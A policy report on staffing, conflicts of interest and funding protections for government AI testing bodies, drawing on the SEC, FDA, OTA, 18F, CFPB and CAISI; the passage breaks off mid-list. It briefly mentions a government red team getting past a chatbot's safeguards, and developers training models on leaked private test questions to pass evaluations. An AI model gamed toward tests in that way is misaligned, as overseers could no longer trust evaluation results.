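The doctors Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* reports that 15 of the 26 who left the agency later worked or consulted for drug companies. Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* reports that the doctors could not determine what the other 11 did next, so the true number may be higher.

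These figures show that the move is common, but they do not support either theory, because Bien and Prasad did not compare the decisions of reviewers who left with those of reviewers who stayed. A full comparison was impossible because the FDA keeps its rejections secret. Prasad worries that reviewers who hope to work "on the other side of the table" will give companies the benefit of the doubt. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, replied that so many people look at each important decision that one lenient reviewer could hardly change it.

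### Why the results differ and which case AI testing resembles

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because the officials do different work and have different prospective employers. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants lawyers who know how to win SEC cases, which they can prove only by winning some. A law firm that applies for patents gains nothing from an examiner who rejects its applications, and it knows who rejected them because the examiner's name is on the cover sheet of every letter.

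SEC lawyers also face closer scrutiny than patent examiners. Judges and opposing lawyers see everything an SEC lawyer does in court. A senior examiner has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp", since supervisors are busy and rejections slow down their unit.

In *Leave the Door Open?*, Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026) examine the careers of 6,430 directors and executives of large American companies. They conclude that moves out of government, and the harm those moves are likely to cause, vary with the agency, the person's seniority and the kind of company the person joins. They argue that the rules should vary as well.

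AI testing includes both kinds of work, as the table shows.

| Work | Likely private employer | How strictness looks to that employer | Who can check the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyer in court | Law firms that defend companies | Proof of a skill it sells | Judges and opposing lawyers |
| Patent examiner | Law firms that apply for patents | An obstacle | A supervisor, often only formally |
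| AI tester who attacks safeguards | Developers and private auditors | Proof of a skill it needs | The developer, by repeating the attack |
| Official who judges whether a developer has done enough | Developers and private auditors | An obstacle | Depends on the body's procedures |

Hoping for an industry job should make testers who try to break a model's safeguards work harder, as with the SEC lawyers. AISI's red team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and told the company how. An engineer who can do that is more attractive to OpenAI, which employs people to find the same weaknesses.

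The EU AI Office's compliance work is closer to patent examining. In private dialogues with a developer, its staff have to decide whether the answers are good enough, and the developer will know which staff were difficult. An AISI researcher is in the same position when deciding whether to call a risk "moderate" or "serious" in a confidential report. Outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether the milder word was justified.

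AI also has far fewer employers than the patent field. In the patent data, firms that hired at least one examiner filed about 29 per cent of the applications. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and any of them might hire a good tester, so nearly every model a government tests comes from a possible future employer. But AISI and the US centre cannot block a release or fine anyone, so their staff have less to offer a developer than the EU's officials do.

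Zheng also proposes, in *The revolving door*, that officials may favour rules that expand the market for services they will later sell. For example, a government tester who plans to start an auditing company would benefit from a law that makes audits compulsory. This incentive could lead officials to support too much regulation of a particular kind, rather than too little.

Nobody has yet studied AI testers in this way, and there are too few of them for the methods that worked on a million patents. Governments could at least record where former staff go, as Eckstein and colleagues advise. If they also kept each tester's original findings, researchers could compare the findings of testers who later joined developers with those of testers who did not.

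### Staff who come from developers

Critics also worry about people moving from industry into government. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she joined AISI, and Irving came from Google DeepMind. According to AISI, Irving and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI could hardly have built its team without such hires, because most people who have worked on frontier models did so at a developer.

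The SEC study offers some reassurance. In a smaller dataset, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the results of lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms and those of other lawyers. Someone who used to work for a developer may also be harder to fool, because they know where a company would hide a weak result.

A subtler danger is that recruits bring the industry's assumptions with them, which scholars call cultural capture. ProMarket describes a possible example at the SEC. Only five of its enforcement lawyers in 2019 had experience suing companies on behalf of shareholders, and none of those employed in 2015 had left to do that work. Lawyers who moved in and out of the SEC evidently came from the side of the profession that defends companies, and they may have shared that side's view of what a reasonable case looks like.

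Irving describes something similar in himself. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks groupthink is one reason companies' safety teams consider only a fairly narrow range of strategies. He changed his mind after working with people from other backgrounds, which suggests that a testing body should mix former developer staff with academics, security specialists and career officials, as AISI already does to some extent.

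### Remedies and what they cost in recruits

#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period restricts what people may do for a time after they leave government. The details vary widely:

- In the United States, senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. Former staff may never represent someone else before the government on a specific matter that they handled themselves. Neither rule would normally stop a tester at the US centre from joining a developer the next day.
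- In the UK, senior officials need approval for many outside jobs for up to two years, and the government can impose a waiting period or other conditions.
- Former EU staff have to report new jobs for two years. Their institution can forbid a job that is related to their last three years of work and conflicts with its interests.

A ban on lobbying is easy to get around. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that when Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the SEC for a year but could still give "behind-the-scenes" advice. A former AI tester's knowledge would be more useful to a developer than their contacts. For example, they might remember the private questions in a biology test, which the developer could use to train its model to pass. Confidentiality rules help, but the testing body should also replace its most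 sensitive questions when someone who knows them joins a developer.

Banning former staff from working for developers at all would be more effective, but it would deter recruits. A software engineer with median pay would lose more than $500,000 by waiting a year, over two and a half times AISI's top technical salary. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against such restrictions despite their own findings, because talented people might never join the patent office, and those who did might not work as hard. Lucca and colleagues are similarly cautious about restricting bank regulators, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

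A temporary ban on joining industry after leaving government would be especially hard to combine with fixed terms, because few engineers will apply for a three-year job if they are then barred from the best jobs in their field.

The government could pay people while they wait to join a developer. If 25 of AISI's testers left for developers each year, paying each of them for a year at £105,000, the middle of its advertised salary range, would cost about £2.6 million, or 4 per cent of its planned annual budget. AISI could afford to do this for every tester who left, but it could save money by restricting the ban to those who had judged a particular developer's safety measures. Testers who had only attacked a developer's safeguards have less reason to be lenient.

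#### Recusal

Recusal means officials stay out of decisions in which they have a personal interest. US law already requires it of federal employees who are negotiating for a job with a company, and it deters few recruits. But the patent examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them. A rule that applies only once job talks have started would miss such leniency.

Recusal is also difficult in a small team. If two of a centre's four biologists came from Anthropic, only the other two could test Anthropic's models. A recused director is a bigger problem, because the director has to take part in the most important decisions about every leading developer.

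Even a well-designed recusal may fail politically. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, when he took a job in September 2026 representing Anthropic to foreign governments. ARIA was a customer of Anthropic. A government department had approved safeguards that kept him out of any decision in which the two roles might conflict. Five days after he started the job, under pressure from senior MPs, he announced he would leave ARIA (The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*). Nobody had accused him of doing anything improper. Clifford had also helped set up the taskforce that became AISI, and MPs would probably have been even less forgiving if he had chaired that testing body.

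#### Selling shares

Selling shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it can be extremely expensive for early employees and investors. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. According to The Star, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was heading for $900 billion in May 2026. At that valuation, a stake worth $100,000 in early 2023 would have grown to more than $20 million, before allowing for shares issued since. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that selling "wasn't a trivial decision at all".

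Federal employees who have to sell shares can often defer the capital gains tax, but they still give up any later growth. A government could let junior testers keep shares in one developer if they never work on its models or its rivals', but there are so few developers that this would leave them little to test. The rule makes more sense for people who only build software or run computing systems. Governments will probably have to require anyone who judges models to sell, and accept that some candidates will refuse.

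#### Secondments

Secondments let people work for the government while another employer keeps their job open and sometimes pays them. They help recruitment because nobody has to give up a career. But when the employer is an AI developer, they also create the most direct conflict of interest, since the tester knows where they will work next and who will decide on their promotion.

Borrowing staff from universities and non-profits is safer. The main US law on such exchanges, which DARPA uses for some of its programme managers, covers both but excludes profit-making companies. The US centre could therefore borrow a university microbiologist for two years with little risk of a conflict of interest. Some academics receive money from developers, so the centre would still have to ask about funding.

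#### A second opinion

None of these measures deals fully with an official who is slightly too kind to every company that might one day offer a job. Sharfstein's defence of the FDA suggests another approach, preventing one person's leniency from settling the outcome. A testing body could have testers record their conclusions before the developer sees them. It could also pick a tenth of its evaluations at random and have a second tester, preferably from a different background, reach a verdict without knowing the first. These second tests would take roughly four more staff and $1.4 million a year in the Institute for Progress's plan for a fully equipped American centre, which has about 39 people running evaluations, and they would not put anyone off applying.

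## Which government technology bodies lost their funding and which kept it

A testing body that pays well, hires quickly and keeps its best people can still lose them all in one budget vote. The US Congress closed its own technology office this way in 1995. In early 2025 the Trump administration shut one team of government software engineers and gave another a different job. The regulators of nuclear power, drugs and consumer finance had stronger protections, but these worked against only some threats.

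### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it had stopped trusting the president's experts. Members were voting on missile defences and energy projects using figures from the agencies that wanted the money. One Republican, Charles Mosher, complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Supporters of in-house AI testing now make much the same complaint, that officials have less expertise than the developers they oversee.

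A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It chose the director for up to six years and could dismiss him early. Committee chairs requested most of the studies, and the board had to approve them. The law barred OTA from running laboratories, so its staff assessed other people's evidence rather than running their own tests.

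OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 prices. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143 from 1985, but contractors brought the total to about 200 people in the early 1990s. The office produced roughly 750 publications in two decades.

A staff of this size could not cover every subject from nuclear weapons to hip fractures, so OTA consulted about 2,000 outside experts a year, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*. For a 1993 study of drug companies' costs, it put economists, activists and company officials on the same advisory panel. Panel members gave advice and criticism, but OTA's staff usually wrote the report, so the experts did not have to agree. The report set out the arguments for and against several policies and left the choice to Congress.

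Some of this work changed laws or saved money. In 1983 OTA found no scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress restricted the practice. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican on the board, credited another study with saving $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration, about 17 times OTA's annual budget.

The bipartisan board did not keep politics out of OTA at first. Some board members placed their aides on its staff, and in 1977 critics accused the chairman, Senator Ted Kennedy, of trying to take the office over. A new director, Russell Peterson, insisted on controlling all hiring. By Peterson's account, when a senator threatened to halve the budget, Peterson replied that he "would rather have half the budget and a credible organization". He got control of hiring, and OTA's reputation improved.

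OTA's most damaging dispute was over missile defence. In April 1984 it published a paper by a contractor, the physicist Ashton Carter, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter thought the system so unlikely to work as promised that national policy should not depend on it. OTA had skipped its usual advisory panel for this paper, which left the agency more exposed when the Pentagon and the White House attacked the paper. Fuller reports in 1985 and 1988 were also pessimistic, and many Republicans remembered them.

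### The votes that closed it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government spending, including Congress's own. The House spending bill for 1996 included no money for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

Vic Fazio, a Democrat, proposed restoring the money. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed a compromise that would cut OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. The House backed Houghton's version by 228 to 201, then rejected the amended proposal by 213 to 214, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Democrats said the House leaders had ignored two members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to a second vote, and the House approved the $15 million by 220 to 204. The Congressional Research Service later wrote that this transfer did not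 pass, but the vote counts published at the time show that it did.

The Senate voted 54 to 45 in July against a similar rescue plan (AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995)). Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on one bill, and nearly all the Republicans among them opposed OTA. Ron Packard, the chairman of the House subcommittee, had already promised to "fight to shut it down in conference". The final agreement provided $3,615,000 for an orderly shutdown (Congressional Record (1995)). OTA closed on 29 September 1995, although a few people stayed into 1996 to finish closing it.

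### Why Congress chose OTA

Packard's official reason was that the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, could do the same work. GAO's later output does not support that claim. It published its first technology assessment in 2002 and only 16 by April 2020, less than one a year.

Partisan hostility is a more plausible explanation, though some evidence counts against it. Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on missile defence "both pernicious and distorted", and other conservatives thought it presented liberal policies as science. But Republicans controlled the Senate when Carter's paper came out, and Congress still raised OTA's staff limit from 139 to 143 for the following year. Republicans were also among OTA's main defenders in 1995. Orrin Hatch, whose fierce quarrel with OTA over a proposed population study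 led its director to resign in 1979, co-sponsored the Senate plan to save it, while Harry Reid, a Democrat, called OTA a luxury and wanted it closed.

OTA's critics also complained that its reports took 18 to 24 months and often arrived after Congress had made its decision. This was a real weakness, but speed was probably not Congress's main concern, because Packard and his committee named a possible substitute that was just as slow: the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisers. The Academies' studies took about 18 months on average, and arranging a contract beforehand often took another six to nine months.

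A shortage of defenders mattered more. OTA worked mostly for committee chairs, so junior members had little reason to care about it, and the many new Republicans barely knew it existed. No industry or group of voters depended on it either. Nearly half the Senate and a small majority of the House still voted to keep it in some form, but hardly any of its supporters were among the leaders and negotiators who decided the final bill.

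The best explanation for the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is that it was an easy way to look serious about cutting spending. In April 1995, a witness from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told Congress that OTA did "good work and useful work" but that abolishing it would give Republicans the moral authority to make larger cuts elsewhere. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, consider this motive far more important than resentment over missile defence or the belief that OTA's staff leaned left. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, likewise concludes that Congress targeted OTA because it had a tiny budget, a low profile and no constituency.

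Fazio pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, more than OTA's whole budget. Houghton's compromise would have saved a third of that budget and kept the work going, but the leaders wanted to say they had abolished an agency. The same negotiations took $18.5 million from GAO on top of what the House had already cut. The GAO cuts saved much more than eliminating OTA did, but GAO survived, with about a fifth fewer staff in 1996 than in 1994.

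A small AI testing body therefore should not count on its low cost to protect it from cuts. Its supporters could reduce the risk by making it useful to many legislators, and to hospitals, banks and utilities that would complain if it closed.

### Attempts to revive it, and GAO's technology team

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board, but no Congress has done so. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to restart OTA, and the Senate removed the money. Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, introduced bills to revive it in every Congress from 2015 to 2024, according to CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. One had 51 co-sponsors, including the Republican Elise Stefanik. In May 2025 he and 33 colleagues asked for $6 million again (CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress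 underscore the need*).

Congress has slowly built up a substitute for OTA at GAO, which had other work to justify its budget. GAO began with a trial study of fingerprint and face recognition at the borders, using the National Academies to find outside experts. In January 2019 it set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff and plans to grow to as many as 140, about the size of OTA's permanent staff. The team also audits federal science programmes and advises on computer security, so it does not spend all its time on new technologies.

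Congress directed this work mainly through committee reports that accompany spending bills, and never wrote the team into law. In July 2026 a biotechnology commission set up by Congress published a draft bill that would write it into law (NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026)). The commission also drafted a bill to create a separate congressional science adviser, as the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended in 2019.

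Belonging to a large agency protects GAO's technology team from being abolished as OTA was, since nobody can claim credit for abolishing an agency by closing one of its teams. But hostility toward GAO also threatens the team. GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved. In June 2025 a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget by 48 per cent, from $811.9 million to $415 million. Democrats blamed the vote on White House anger over those investigations, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*.

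That cut failed, and GAO's budget for 2026 stayed about the same. For 2027 GAO asked for $860 million and warned that it would have to reduce its workforce even if it got the money (Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026)). Roll Call also reported that the House Appropriations Committee instead approved $611.9 million, a 25 per cent cut, on a party-line vote of 34 to 28. The bill would also stop GAO from suing over withheld money. The dispute wasn't about technology, but GAO would struggle to absorb a cut that large without shrinking its technology team.

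GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. This strongly protects the findings of an independent head, but it would equally protect a partisan one. On 16 November 2026 President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to the post (Rosenberg 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). A Senate aide complained that the White House had bypassed the process that lets both parties in Congress suggest candidates (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*). Ueland denied being "a plant" and promised to oversee the administration he had helped to run (Heckman and Newhouse 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*).

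### The closure of 18F and the conversion of the US Digital Service

18F was a team of software engineers and designers at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. It started in 2014 and helped other agencies build websites and buy technology. On 1 March 2025, GSA told the team that it was closing 18F. 18F had about 85 staff according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025), and about 90 according to Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025).

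The email came from Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran GSA's technology division. He called 18F "non-critical" and cited an order to cut "non-essential consulting", according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). Former staff said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Shedd had called them the "gold standard" of government technology teams. Weeks earlier Elon Musk, who was leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, had announced that 18F was "deleted", as FedScoop noted.

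Saving money is a weak explanation for the closure. Other agencies paid 18F for each project out of their own budgets, but GSA's inspector general found in 2016 that 18F had failed to recover more than $31 million of its costs. Talking Points Memo's *In-House Gov Tech Unit for State of the Art Web Portals Disbanded* therefore overstated the case when it argued from those payments that 18F cost the government nothing. Even so, agencies that still needed the work would have to find other staff or hire contractors, so closing 18F could easily have increased the government's spending on consultants.

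In May 2025, 80 former employees appealed to the board that hears federal employment disputes, arguing that Musk's team had unlawfully targeted them and that GSA had ignored the rules for layoffs (Heckman (2025), in *GSA shutting down 18F was ‘retaliation’ by DOGE*). Those rules can get employees compensation or their jobs back, but they are much less useful for keeping a team together, since its members have to find other work while they wait.

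No law established 18F, so GSA could close it without asking Congress. Its customers were also agencies under the same president, so they were in a weak position to campaign against his cuts.

The US Digital Service lost its original role after President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service on 20 January 2025 and moved it out of the White House budget office. The new name came from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Trump's order described a job similar to the service's old one, modernising federal technology to make government more efficient, but DOGE became best known for cancelling contracts and cutting staff.

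About 40 of the original employees lost their jobs in mid-February. On 25 February, 21 of the remaining 65 or so resigned together, saying they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services. The order set a closing date of 4 July 2026 for a temporary organisation inside the service, but none for the service itself.

Trump could convert the US Digital Service into DOGE quickly because a president had created it. DOGE could use its existing budget, flexible hiring powers and staff with experience inside other agencies' computer systems. An AI testing body with no legal mandate could be converted in the same way. The special pay and quick hiring that help it recruit testers would be just as useful to a government that wanted to give it another job.

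### Fees at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A fee-funded regulator charges the companies it oversees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, recovers most of its annual budget of just under $1 billion from the industry. It charges a little over $300 an hour to review an application, plus an annual fee for each licensed reactor towards general costs.

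The NRC's fees go to the Treasury, so the commission still needs Congress to approve its budget every year. But the fees protect that budget, because cutting it would save the government almost nothing. If Congress cut it by $100 million, the NRC would have to charge companies roughly $100 million less. An agency like OTA is a better target for a politician who wants a symbolic cut. Companies that want to open new plants also need the NRC to have enough reviewers.

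Fees have not protected the NRC's independence. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A month earlier he had ordered the commission to set an 18-month deadline for final decisions on new reactors, and to enforce it by capping the hourly fees it could recover. If reviewers found a problem late and needed more time, the commission might not be able to charge for the extra work.

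The same approach could pay for AI testing. A fully equipped American centre at roughly $140 million a year would cost the six companies in the White House accord about $23 million each, which companies of their size can afford. But with so few payers, any one of them could seriously damage the centre by refusing to pay a voluntary fee. Congress would have to make the fee compulsory and set it by a formula, so that a developer could not bargain over it after a bad test result.

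### Fees and deadlines at the Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992. Companies had complained for years that reviews were too slow, and accepted fees in return for more reviewers and target dates for decisions. The FDA now aims to finish most standard reviews in ten months and urgent ones in six, with up to two extra months for entirely new drugs. The fee for a full application is more than $4 million, and fees pay for well over half of the drug review programme.

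Two features of the law make this money fairly secure. The FDA may use the fees only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug reviews above a minimum level, so Congress cannot withdraw its money and leave the companies to fund the reviews. The fees also expire every five years, next in September 2027, which gives drug companies a strong reason to lobby for their renewal. Each renewal also gives the companies a chance to negotiate over how the FDA works.

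Industry fees gave FDA staff a little protection in 2025. In February the administration dismissed probationary FDA employees, including medical device reviewers, and within days asked many of them to come back. The device industry, whose fees were paying many of the salaries, had objected. In late March the health department announced about 3,500 more job cuts at the FDA. It promised to spare reviewers but made no such promise about the project managers, lawyers and librarians they rely on.

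Deadlines may also have made reviews worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting the FDA's most serious type of warning.

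Drug withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are imprecise. The true figure for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8 times. FDA officials also disputed some of the data. But Carpenter and other colleagues used a larger set of records in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

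Some reviewers probably approved drugs to meet the target when they needed more time. If the drugs approved at the last minute had problems simply because they were the most difficult ones, drugs that took even longer and missed their deadline should have had at least as many, but the 2008 comparison found fewer.

An AI testing body would have much less time for each review than the FDA does. Hassabis's proposed standards body, for example, would get models up to 30 days before release. If its income depended on finishing by then, testers who saw a worrying result on day 28 would be under pressure to explain it away. A safer rule would set a fixed fee, regardless of how long the review took, and let testers extend the review once they had written down a specific concern.

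### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's money and its director

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and other financial companies, is even better protected from Congress. When Congress created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, it expected banks to lobby against the bureau's budget, so it funded the bureau through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of through annual appropriations. The bureau's director decides how much it needs, up to a limit that rises with inflation.

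A trade group for payday lenders argued that this arrangement broke the constitutional rule that only Congress can authorise spending. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress had done enough by passing a law that specified the money's source and purpose. The ruling suggests that Congress could fund an AI testing body in a similar way, without an annual vote.

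Funding from the Federal Reserve did not protect the CFPB from the president, who can dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money that quarter because it already had more than enough, about $710 million. He also ordered staff to stop nearly all their work. In April the bureau tried to lay off almost 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees.

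Congress then cut the limit as well, with a July 2025 budget law that reduced it from 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating costs to 6.5 per cent, before adjusting for inflation. That lowered the most the bureau could take each year from about $820 million to about $450 million. Permanent funding meant the CFPB didn't need Congress to approve its budget every year, but Congress could still cut the limit by nearly half with a single law.

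Courts did more to protect the staff. The employees' union and consumer groups sued, and a federal judge blocked the mass layoffs. An appeals panel sided with the government in August 2025, but in December the full appeals court set that decision aside and agreed to rehear the case. The administration had also argued that the Federal Reserve was losing money and so had no earnings to give the bureau. The judge rejected this argument, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

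The bureau therefore still had money and most of its remaining staff still had jobs, but its leaders had stopped much of its enforcement. An AI testing body with guaranteed funding could likewise end up paying expert testers while a hostile director keeps them from testing anything.

### Which protections shield money, staff and findings

| Body | Legal basis | Funding source | Main defenders | Outcome |
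|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | 1972 law, still in force | Annual vote of Congress | Board members and some committee chairs | Closed in 1995 |
| GAO's technology team | None of its own; GAO has a permanent law | GAO's annual budget | Members of Congress who use GAO's work | Survives, but the House committee wants to cut GAO by 25% |
| 18F | None of its own | Payments from other agencies | Its customers and former staff | Closed in March 2025 |
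| US Digital Service | Presidential decision | White House budget and payments from agencies | The presidents who supported it | Converted to the US DOGE Service in January 2025 |
| NRC | Permanent law | Industry fees, with an annual vote of Congress | Nuclear companies that need licences | Kept its funding, lost some independence |
| FDA drug reviews | Permanent law, fees renewed every five years | Industry fees and an annual vote of Congress | Drug companies and patients | Kept its fees, lost support staff in 2025 |
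| CFPB | 2010 law | Federal Reserve, without an annual vote | Consumer groups, its staff union and Democrats | Funding limit nearly halved in 2025; courts held up mass layoffs |

Compulsory fees and permanent funding protect a body's budget best, because opponents have to change a law to cut it off. 18F was closed even though agencies chose to pay for its services. A legal mandate does little without money. The law establishing OTA is still in force, but the office has had no funding for three decades.

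Funding does not protect staff from a president who wants to remove them. Employment rules and lawsuits helped staff at the CFPB, where judges acted before most of the layoffs took effect, but came too late for 18F, whose staff lost access to their work overnight. Companies that need an agency's decisions can also help protect its staff, as they did for the FDA's device reviewers. AI developers would have the same incentive to help only if they needed a government test before releasing a model.

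A government technology body can protect its findings only if politicians cannot easily dismiss its head, it controls its own hiring, and it has the right to publish. OTA gained control of its hiring under Peterson. Its published work remained available after it closed, and members of Congress looked for its old reports on biological weapons after someone posted anthrax to Congress in 2001. A hostile government could much more easily suppress a confidential test of an AI model.

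AISI's funding protects it better than its legal status does. Its planned £60 million a year until 2029/30 lets it offer staff some security and sign long contracts, but ministers can change that plan, and Parliament still approves public spending every year. No law requires AISI to exist, test models or publish what it finds. A future government could give it a new purpose as quickly as Trump did with the US Digital Service. British civil servants' redundancy rights would make a closure slower and more expensive, but would not keep the testing going.

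The EU AI Office has the opposite problem. The AI Act requires the European Commission to supervise general-purpose models, and the Commission cannot drop that duty unless the European Parliament and the member states change the law. They could also sue the Commission in the EU's Court of Justice if it failed to act. But the Act does not say how many testers the office must have, and the posts planned for 2027 depend on the EU's budget. Officials could nominally meet their legal duties by sending developers letters and holding meetings while the technical team shrank.

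Under the AI Act, a panel of independent experts can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, which gives findings some protection. But the office is part of the European Commission, whose political leaders can decide how hard to press a developer. AISI has no equivalent formal warning. Its directors can brief the prime minister directly, but only as long as the prime minister wants to listen.

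## How politics has affected the US AI testing centre since 2023

No law established CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, so two presidents and their commerce secretaries have been able to set its mission, name and leadership without asking Congress. Its annual budget from Congress has not changed.

### From Biden's institute to Lutnick's centre

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, and called it the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models. In November 2024 it published its first joint evaluation with the UK's AISI, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a timeline from the EA Crux Project.

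President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The centre survived because it belonged to NIST and had money from Congress, but it lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February. At the time, the administration was dismissing recent hires across the government. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that America needed more staff at NIST to stay ahead in AI. It especially criticised the loss of officials who understood the law on semiconductor subsidies. NIST has published no headcount for the AI centre, so it is unclear how many testers left.

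In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI's new mission included opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of NIST's page. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate".

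In September 2025 the US testing centre, CAISI, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and that their censorship might pose risks to users. Two people told Transformer in 2026 that the centre had also kept testing American models much as it had under Biden.

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, FedScoop reports. The low funding therefore began under Biden and was not a punishment from Trump.

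### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

According to MeriTalk, *The Washington Post* reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. He had been in the job for four days. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

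The Commerce Department's version appeared in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still completing onboarding when the department selected Fall. An unnamed official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

In both accounts, the government gave Burns the job and took it back within days. The accounts differ on whether he had started work and who made the decision. The Commerce official gave no reason for the removal, so the Daily Signal's version does not contradict the Post's explanation that Burns lost the job because of Anthropic. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was still asking the Commerce Department to justify the removal.

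If the Post is right, the case will make it harder to recruit from AI developers, because candidates now have reason to fear losing a government job if their former employer quarrels with the White House.

### The June 2026 executive order

The centre's work was expanding when Burns left. On 5 May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. NIST announced at the same time that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. Transformer reports that later that month the Commerce Department removed its description of the new agreements from its website without explanation.

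The White House had meanwhile prepared an executive order on testing and invited AI executives to the signing. It abruptly postponed the event in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

The text, Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber abilities:

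1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests and a threshold for calling something a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
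4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with the aim of improving the security of critical infrastructure.

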